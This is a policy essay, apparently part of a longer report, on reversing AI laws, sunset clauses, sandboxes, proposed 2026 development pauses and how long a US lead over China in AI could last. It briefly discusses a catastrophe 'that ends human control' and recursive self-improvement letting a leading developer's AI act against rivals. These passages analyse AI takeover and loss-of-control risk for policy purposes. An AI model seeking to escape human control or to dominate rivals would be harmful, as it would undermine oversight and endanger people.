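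### What has happened to the first AI laws

The EU and Colorado each passed a broad AI law in 2024 and changed it before its main obligations took effect. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk and places its heaviest ordinary duties on "high-risk" uses such as analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package to simplify digital regulation (Euronews, 2025). The member states and Parliament then agreed to a delay (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*).

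The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the delay was meant to have technical standards and support ready before enforcement began. The law also postponed the duty to mark AI-generated content to 2 December 2026.

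Most of the AI Act survived the amendments. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the Act keeps its risk-based approach. The amendments also made it stricter in places. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited uses and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises parts of the Act. The amendments gave companies more time, but if entrenchment begins with an agency that has staff and duties to defend, they may also have made the Act harder to remove.

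Colorado went further. Its 2024 law aimed to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination and placed obligations on the developers of AI systems and the businesses that use them. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and the AI company xAI sued over it in April 2026 (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), the state repealed the law on 14 May and replaced it with one that applies from 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its effects on people.

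The argument has since moved to the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for the duties to start at least twelve months after the rules are final. The state's lawyers had kept the January date but said they would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that this statement does not bind anyone who enforces the law later. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations pressed for stronger rules.

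Legislators easily changed both laws within about two years of adopting them, which is evidence against the fear that a legislature's first AI law will be permanent. But they did so when change was easiest. Companies had prepared for the duties but did not yet have to comply, and few had anything to gain from keeping them. Officials had not spent years enforcing the duties, and no firm had used them to keep out a competitor. The high-risk duties also had not halted any line of work long enough for the people doing it to move to other work. The American supersonic ban, too, would have been easier to change in 1973 than it was in 2025. A stronger test of how hard AI rules are to change will come when legislators try to loosen duties that companies have already paid to meet. For Europe's stand-alone high-risk systems, that cannot happen before December 2027.

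## Can rules be written so that they end?

European and Colorado legislators had to pass new laws to change their first AI rules. They could have written an end into those rules from the start. A sunset clause sets an expiry date, a mandatory review requires officials to reconsider a rule at set intervals, and a regulatory sandbox relaxes the rule for a few firms for a limited time. A pause can end after a fixed period or when a condition is met. These options differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

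| Device | If nobody acts | What may be impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule lapses | Whatever people do once the rule has gone |
| Mandatory review | The rule continues | The entrenchment that built up before the review |
| Regulatory sandbox | The firm's exemption ends | Customers' dependence on the product, and any lasting harm from the trial |
| Pause of fixed length | Development resumes, whether or not it is safer | Benefits that people missed, and any lead lost to a rival |
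| Pause with a release condition | The pause continues | The same losses, with no limit on how long they build up |

### Sunset clauses

A law with a sunset clause expires unless enough people agree to renew it, while a law without one stays in force until enough people agree to repeal it. In the United States, renewal or repeal normally needs the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose each has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a rule, independently of the others. The chance that all three support renewal is 0.7³, or 34 per cent, and the chance that all three support repeal is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. The rule would therefore survive 34 per cent of the time with a sunset clause and 97 per cent of the time without one. In practice the three agree more often than this, which narrows the gap, but a sunset clause still makes a fairly popular rule much easier to lose.

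The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 ended in this way. For ten years, Congress banned the manufacture and civilian sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal of the ban to another bill, and President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal. But senators then voted down the whole bill, and the House never voted on renewal. The ban expired that September.

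Ten years may have been too short to find out whether the federal assault weapons ban worked. Owners could keep and resell weapons made before the ban, so the existing supply shrank slowly. The criminologist Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, said it was therefore too early for a final verdict, though he expected a renewed ban to have a small effect on gun violence at best. After the ban lapsed, Americans bought millions more of these rifles, and by the early 2020s the gun industry's trade association put the number in circulation at more than 20 million. Congress could pass the same law again, but it would have far less effect. Similarly, if a ban on publishing model weights lapsed, any weights published before it was renewed would stay in circulation.

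Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been much harder to end. Congress passed it in 2008 to let the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, and the government also obtains Americans' messages to those foreigners. Congress extended it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with shorter extensions when it ran out of time. Each deadline gave critics a chance to bargain, and they won some limits on how the FBI may search the data. In 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed on a tie of 212 to 212. The surveillance court had already approved another year of collection, so the programme could have continued for months even if the law had lapsed.

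Intelligence agencies use Section 702 every day and can tell Congress what they would lose without it. No agency depended on the assault weapons ban that way, and gun owners campaigned hard against it. An agency that licensed frontier models would have a similar interest in renewal, but parts of a rich industry would want the law to lapse.

Partial counts suggest that legislators usually renew laws that are due to expire. Of the 16 surveillance provisions in the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire at the end of 2005, Congress made 14 permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020, after several renewals. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. In 1974 the British Parliament passed an emergency anti-terrorism law that would lapse after six months unless renewed. Versions of it lasted more than 25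 years, until a permanent law replaced them.

Texas has put its agencies through sunset reviews since 1977. In several hundred reviews, its legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 into others. These reviews take a lot of work. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states adopted sunset laws, but the political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them.

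Choosing the length of a sunset clause is particularly difficult for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. He notes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading developers. A ten-year law would outlast the systems that legislators had in mind, but shortening the term to one year would require a legislature that can reach a decision every year.

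A mandatory review avoids the risk of an accidental lapse. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to check the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. But the Act stays in force whatever the Commission finds, unless legislators amend it. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office found that American agencies' mandatory reviews of their own regulations usually led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to change more often. This is partly because agencies choose to review rules they already doubt, but it also suggests that requiring a review does little to overcome an agency's reluctance to change a rule.

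### Does a sandbox teach regulators or establish products?

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first large sandbox for financial technology in 2016. Of the 146 firms that applied in the first two rounds, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those tested their products. About 90 per cent of the firms that finished testing in the first round were soon moving towards a wider launch. The economist Giulio Cornelli and three colleagues later compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that had not. They found that entering increased the capital a firm raised by 15 per cent and its chance of raising any capital by half.

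These results show that the sandbox helped firms, but they don't measure what the FCA learned or whether customers were better off. A 90 per cent success rate might mean that the FCA chose good products, or that its tests rarely stopped a bad one.

An American trial of AI lending taught the regulator something useful, but ending the trial did not take the product off the market. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, that it did not intend to take action against the company under fair-lending law. In return, Upstart supplied data on its decisions. In 2019 the Bureau reported that Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 16 per cent lower on average. In 2022 Upstart asked to end the arrangement early because it wanted to change its model without waiting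 for the Bureau's review. By then it was a listed company, and it went on lending.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox. This year's amendments moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027, so a country that uses all the time allowed will leave firms only four months to learn from a sandbox before they must comply. Firms that follow an agreed plan in good faith are safe from fines under the Act but must still pay for any damage they cause, and officials can stop a trial if they cannot reduce a serious risk. The Act also lets firms test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox for six months, extendable once by six more, but only if people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This condition would allow a trial of a system that sorts job applications, because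 someone can look at a rejected application again, but rule out a trial whose effects nobody could reverse.

In 2024 Utah created an AI office that can relax state rules for a firm for up to 12 months and extend the arrangement once, for another 12. One early agreement covered ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot for schools. The office also studied mental health chatbots in general, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts the sale of users' data. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement that lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can act alone. Utah's AI law was itself due to expire in May 2025, but the legislature extended it to July 2027.

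The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would allow much longer exemptions. AI companies could apply to the White House science office for waivers from federal regulations. Each waiver would last two years, but renewals could extend it to ten. The office would also report to Congress on which regulations might need changing, based on the results of the waivers.

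Utah's chatbot law is good evidence that a sandbox programme can help a legislature write better rules. But the longer a trial runs, and the more people use the product, the harder it is to act on a bad result. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommend sandboxes for some AI systems, based on a model in which the regulator can withdraw a system after the trial. A regulator can probably do that after a one-year trial with a few hundred patients. After ten years, customers and investors would have adapted to the exemption, much as firms adapt to a rule. Officials can guard against this by limiting the number of users and deciding before the trial begins which results would end it.

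### The pauses proposed in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The following month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four ways to slow development.

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. They could, for example, have to spend all their computing power on serving customers. This is a stopgap until other rules allow training to resume.
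- **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies spend at least 70 per cent on serving customers, for example, and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish. The government adjusts the shares as it measures what the models can do.
- **Older models for AI research.** Companies may use a model to help develop AI only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1 per cent chance per month of a catastrophe that ends human control.

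The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest measures and move towards the limit on risk. It thinks this limit is the best option if assessors are competent, but also the easiest to abuse. None of the options has a set end date. The group expects a purely American slowdown to have a "fairly limited shelf-life", because it estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped. An international agreement could last much longer. The group's *AI 2040* recommends one in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes the plan as a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries advancing slowly instead of racing in secret.

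In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a more limited measure, a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes a further proposal to block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities have grown faster than their safety and security.

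Anthropic has also adopted three restrictions that end in different ways. The first lasts a fixed 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model to make later models more capable. The second has a minimum length but can be extended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. The third has no set length. Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, and Anthropic alone decides when each condition has been met.

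In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that 14 days is far too short. If, as he supposes, six more generations of models stood between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capability, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei's answer is that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes this remark in connection with the six-week delay.

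In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

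A complete pause also buys less time than its length suggests. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which is assumed to take 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and the speed of research rises with its square root, so it doubles every 12. If companies pause for *m* months at the start but keep adding chips, the end of the period arrives late by

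12 × log₂[1 + (2^(*m*/12) − 1)/2^(18/12)] months.

A 12-month pause produces a delay of only 5.2 months, because research restarts at twice its original speed. The formula gives a delay of about 12.5 months for a two-year pause. To keep the whole 12-month delay, companies would have to restart with an eighth of their computing power on capability research instead of the usual half. So if the aim is to gain time, a rule that ends a pause also needs to limit how fast development resumes. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if an international agreement collapsed, the unused computing power could make progress dangerously fast.

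### Would a pause ever end?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom fears that a pause in AI development might never end. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) mainly models when to deploy superintelligence, but it also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that supporters present as a brief moratorium might become a "de facto permaban", or governments might keep extending it without ever making it permanent. The world would then never get the benefits of superintelligence, which Bostrom thinks could include cures for all diseases. He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters.

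Supporters of a global pause reply that a real one would have no fixed length. It would end when governments agreed to end it, either because they believed development was safe or because they accepted the risk. A proposed agreement led by the United States and China would similarly halt dangerous advances until developers could proceed safely, while people kept using today's AI. On this view, a pause is working as intended if it continues because nobody has made AI safe.

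That answers the complaint that people would be misled about how long the pause would last, but not Bostrom's fear that it would never end. Requiring consensus makes a pause very hard to lift. If ten governments had to agree to lift it, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten would agree would be about 11 per cent. But a pause also holds only while governments keep cooperating, and any major power could end it by resuming development. An international pause could therefore end too soon as well as last too long.

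People must also be able to check whether the release condition has been met. The American supersonic ban lasted for decades partly because there was no agreed noise limit, whereas scientists could test the fears behind the recombinant DNA moratorium. "Consensus on safety" is closer to the supersonic case. A numerical limit on risk would require assessors to estimate a danger that nobody has measured, even though it sounds more precise.

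Gan's model shows how uncertain the length of such a pause could be. In the model, a ceiling on monthly risk close to the AI Futures Project's 1 per cent delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. At half the expected productivity, the ceiling raises the total chance of catastrophe during the period by 6.6 percentage points compared with developing at full speed, because existing AI models remain dangerous while companies wait. No rule in the model can guarantee both the ceiling and a maximum delay of 12 months if safety research may be only half as productive as expected. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements, but the conflict does not depend on them. A government that does not know how productive safety research will be cannot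 guarantee both the length of a pause and how safe AI will be when it ends.

Bostrom recommends deciding on the evidence instead of setting a date, so that developers proceed quickly when safety tests go well and wait when the tests go badly. He adds that this works only if decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results. His critics would probably accept the principle, but they disagree with him about how often the tests would go badly and who should have the benefit of the doubt when the results are unclear.

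### The cost of making a rule temporary

A firm may wait for a temporary rule to end. Suppose a firm can redesign a product to meet a rule at a one-time cost of 30, or stay out of the market at a cost of 8 a year. If the rule has three years left, waiting costs 24, so the firm waits. If the firm expects the rule to be permanent, it redesigns. If there is a chance *q* that legislators will extend the rule for another three years, waiting costs 24 + 24*q* on average, so the firm should redesign once *q* is above 25 per cent. A sunset clause therefore weakens a rule most when firms believe the rule will end.

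AI companies could also use a pause to prepare for its end. The AI Futures Project notes that they might stockpile training data and that their staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

American wind farms show how strongly firms respond to an expiry date, though the law in this case was a subsidy. Congress let a tax credit for wind power lapse at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003. In the year after each lapse, new wind capacity fell by 73 to 93 per cent, partly because developers had hurried to finish projects before the deadline.

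Protection can also lapse when almost everyone wants to keep it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that protected about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants against terrorism. One senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired that month. Two years later Congress had still not revived it. In October 2025 a law that shielded companies from liability for sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown. Neither lapse resulted from new evidence about the danger.

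Deadlines for officials can weaken a rule in a similar way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so how well the requirement worked would depend on the centre's staff and equipment. Without a deadline, though, an understaffed centre could delay a release indefinitely.

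Other laws can limit the damage when a temporary rule lapses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports Amodei's view that a federal AI law should let states go further in most areas and should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm. If such a law expired, state laws and the courts would still give some protection. If the federal law had replaced them, people could be left with none until legislators acted again.

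## Can a lost lead in AI be regained?

A pause in AI development can do lasting damage even if it ends on schedule, because a rival may move ahead in the meantime. People who oppose slowing AI development usually have this in mind when they talk about losing a race with China, but some losses would be much more permanent than others. A country may be second only until its developers release better models. It may also lose the chips, skilled staff and investors it needs to catch up, and take years to rebuild them, as the American nuclear industry has. The loss would be strictly irreversible only if the winner could prevent the country from ever catching up, for example by sabotaging its data centres.

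Many safety rules would delay a leading developer very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. With a 2 per cent increase, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best would instead train one about 9.8 times as big. If developers' computing power doubles every six months, they make up that difference in about five days. A pause sets the leader back far more, because its rival keeps working throughout.

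### What makes a lead last, and what wears it away

CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, argues that an advantage in computing power reinforces itself. The country with the most chips can train the best models and also run the experiments that lead to better ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models can also pull ahead by training on user feedback, and that revenue brings in further investment. Experienced staff also remember failed experiments, which companies seldom publish.

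Other knowledge spreads easily. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which left Google trailing in 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a rival company, in 2021. The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an extreme case in which every company publishes its findings at once. No company can then get ahead, so none has a reason to race, and a stage of development that would take 18 months with three companies racing takes 69 months instead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

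Followers can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. American companies strengthened their defences against it in 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot still released a much better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that October, as a Chinese commentary points out (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). This is evidence that Moonshot does not rely only on distillation, though it doesn't show how much distillation had helped before. Theft would be faster. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) warns that a state that stole model weights or secret algorithms could wipe out much of the American lead overnight.

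Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, but a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The AI Futures Project explains that national totals are misleading because each country's chips are divided among many companies. Even Google, which probably has the most computing power, has only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced supply.

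Even a large advantage in computing power may be worth only a few months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. If available computing power also doubles every six months, a company with 3.5 times less of it than a rival with the same algorithms would reach each result about six months later (log₂(3.5)/(1/6 + 1/8)). The disadvantage may matter more as models grow. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judges that China has enough chips to match American training runs that use about 100,000 of them, but expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030.

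### How far ahead is the leader?

The simplest measure of a lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates this with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that level, on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model.

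The lag also depends on which release date is used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, before it published the weights. Using that date, the lag was only 52 days. This figure is better for comparing countries, because a government does not need published weights to benefit from its own companies' models. Open-weight models are also not all Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, so China leads in open models by about three months.

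The choice of tests can change the measured gap by several months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, and a follower with fewer resources may have more reason to do so. Tests also stop separating models once all of them score well, so the research firm SemiAnalysis divides its comparison into eras.

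| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model (Chinese) with closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model with closed models, same date | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models, average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
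| AI Futures Project | China with the United States, a judgement from August 2026 | 4 to 8 months |

American companies are also close together. In October, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its main index, and Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came next with 55, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 53. A company can therefore fall behind a foreign rival while another company keeps its country in the lead.

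All the measured gaps in the table leave out models that companies keep private. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This omission will matter more now that Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the public. If its private models keep improving, public rankings could show rivals catching up even though the real gap has not changed.

### How long could a leader stop?

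The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development, which is longer than China's present lag. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, so it would slow down once there was nothing new to copy.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a model. The follower moves forward through its own research, at speed *a*, and through copying, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the leader halts and those two numbers stay fixed, the follower catches up after

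*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Suppose the leader advances by one unit a month and the follower, six units behind, keeps pace by gaining 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from copying. If the leader halts, copying slows as the gap closes, yielding only 0.4 units a month once the gap has halved. The follower therefore needs about 12 months to cover the six units that the leader covered in six months. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months.

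Gan took the 12-month catch-up time, along with a six-month lag, from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much copying would make the two consistent. In his full model, in which both countries' computing power keeps growing, copying has to account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. In his table of alternatives, part of which appears below, the lag is still six months but the follower depends less on copying.

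| Share of follower's progress from copying | Follower's own research speed (leader = 1) | Months to catch a leader that halts now | Months to catch up after both have paused for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| None | 1.00 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

The 12-month figure is for a very weak follower, whose own research is equivalent to having 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. Parrack's estimates suggest a stronger follower, because he thinks the leading American company's 3.5-fold advantage lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart at equal capability. The follower's speed would then be about 0.53 of the leader's. That falls between two rows of the table, so a halted leader would have six to seven and a half months.

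A leader that slows down can keep its lead for longer than one that stops. In Gan's main case, it can keep its lead indefinitely by spending 0.86 per cent of its computing power on capability research, instead of the usual 50 per cent. This figure also depends on the follower's speed. With Parrack's estimate of that speed, the same formula gives about 14 per cent, which would still be a drastic cut in research.

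In Gan's model, a leader can be overtaken and still win. If the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower carries on, the follower passes it after a year and then has nobody left to copy. The leader keeps adding chips during the pause, so when it restarts it needs only 3.6 months to develop AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and it gets there first. The result could easily be different if the follower were stronger or if the leader's investors stopped buying chips during the pause.

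The last column of the table covers a pause that both countries have agreed to. Their models stay the same, but their computing power grows 16-fold in two years, so a country that secretly resumed research would catch up much sooner, leaving the other less time to detect the cheating and respond. In Gan's main example, inspections strict enough to deter cheating are worth their cost to both sides until month 18.9 of a 36-month pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

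Whichever row is closest to the truth, the lead allows months of slowing down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowing down, and concludes that the United States probably cannot do this without an international agreement.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

A government can try to prolong its lead in AI by slowing the countries behind it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule intended to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

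Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that, since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt from this second requirement.

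It is too early to see how chip controls have affected Chinese AI models, but in Gan's model even successful controls would delay a follower only modestly. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate of copying lengthens it to 14.9 months, so better security at American companies might do as much as a chip rule. These figures assume that the follower copies most of what it knows. If it relied on its own research instead, chip controls would matter more and security less.

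Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker foreign competition, has described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and keeps its advantage in computing power. In the other, Chinese companies use loopholes in the controls to catch up. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes the belief that the United States can "lock in" its lead through chip design, cloud computing and frontier research. Export controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, lifting the controls will not restore the dependence on foreign chips that made them effective.

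### Two leads that ended

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American intelligence agencies had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953. Soviet scientists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given them details of the American design. The monopoly therefore ended through copying as well as research, and a lead in AI might end the same way.

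During those four years the United States did not stop the Soviet programme. It had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and an attack would have started a war with the largest army in Europe. The United States could never get its monopoly back, but it stayed ahead for another generation. It tested a hydrogen bomb before the Soviet Union did and had more warheads until the late 1970s.

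A lost lead is harder to regain in leading-edge chip manufacturing. Intel was ahead for decades, but its "10-nanometre" process, planned for about 2016, did not reach large-scale production until 2019. The Taiwanese company TSMC overtook it in 2018 with a comparable process. TSMC made chips for Apple and many other customers, so it had more orders, which gave it experience and helped pay for new factories. Intel kept its engineers, factories and tens of billions of dollars in yearly sales, yet it took until 2025 to start volume production with a process meant to catch up, and it still relied on TSMC to make some of its chips.

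Most of Intel's former rivals never caught up again. More than 20 companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but only three did by 2020, because each generation of factories cost more than the last. In AI models, by contrast, companies have changed places repeatedly. 佘 describes Google as rejoining the leaders in October 2026 after people had dismissed it. Recovery is easier in models because a company can adopt a better algorithm in weeks, while a chip factory takes at least several years to build. A country that falls behind in models but keeps its chips is in a much better position than Intel was. A pause that let companies keep serving customers would preserve those chips and most of the revenue that pays for them.

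### Would AI that improves itself make a small lead permanent?

Some people expect this pattern to end with recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. The leader's better models would speed up its research, which would produce still better models, and a follower a few months behind would never catch up.

Faster progress makes a given delay more important, but not necessarily longer. In Gan's scenario, capability runs from 0, when AI automates software engineering, to 100, when it outperforms top experts. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to reach 50 and only three more to reach 100. A follower that repeated the same path six months later would start 6 points behind and be 71 points behind when the leader reached 100. It would still reach 100 six months after the leader.

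The follower's delay grows if only the leader speeds up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, draw on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. If Anthropic kept up that 1.7-fold speed for a year while a rival six months behind stayed at the old speed, the rival would end the year more than 14 months behind at its own pace. If the rival instead matched Anthropic's speed and had only the original gap to cover, its delay would shrink from six months to three and a half. The outcome depends on whether followers can get AI research tools nearly as good as the leader's. So far they often can, because the leading companies sell access to theirs.

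METR's figure is a single estimate for one company, so it doesn't measure how far self-improvement has gone elsewhere. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI will probably arrive in 2027. A leader may also lose time through its own accidents. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, which could erase much of a small lead.

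Among public models, the gap between leaders and followers is not widening, though it should be if self-improvement were already locking in the leaders. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that open-weight models lagged by nearly ten months in December 2024 and by about two to three and a half months in mid-2026. This is evidence against a lock-in so far, but weaker evidence about 2027, because the acceleration at Anthropic is new and its strongest models are private.

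Even a widening gap would be permanent only if the leader used it to stop the others. Gan's main simulations assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from its rival's AI, perhaps by intervening against it. Under that assumption, the chance of a catastrophe after a two-year joint pause is 7 per cent. If the rival instead carries on to the end, the chance is 79 per cent. Both numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's pessimistic judgements, but they differ because of a single assumption about what a winner could do. The United States had a four-year lead with the atomic bomb and did not use it to prevent a rival from catching up. A leader in AI might have six months, but its technology could act much faster than a fleet of bombers.

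## Why is a technology hard to change once it is in use?

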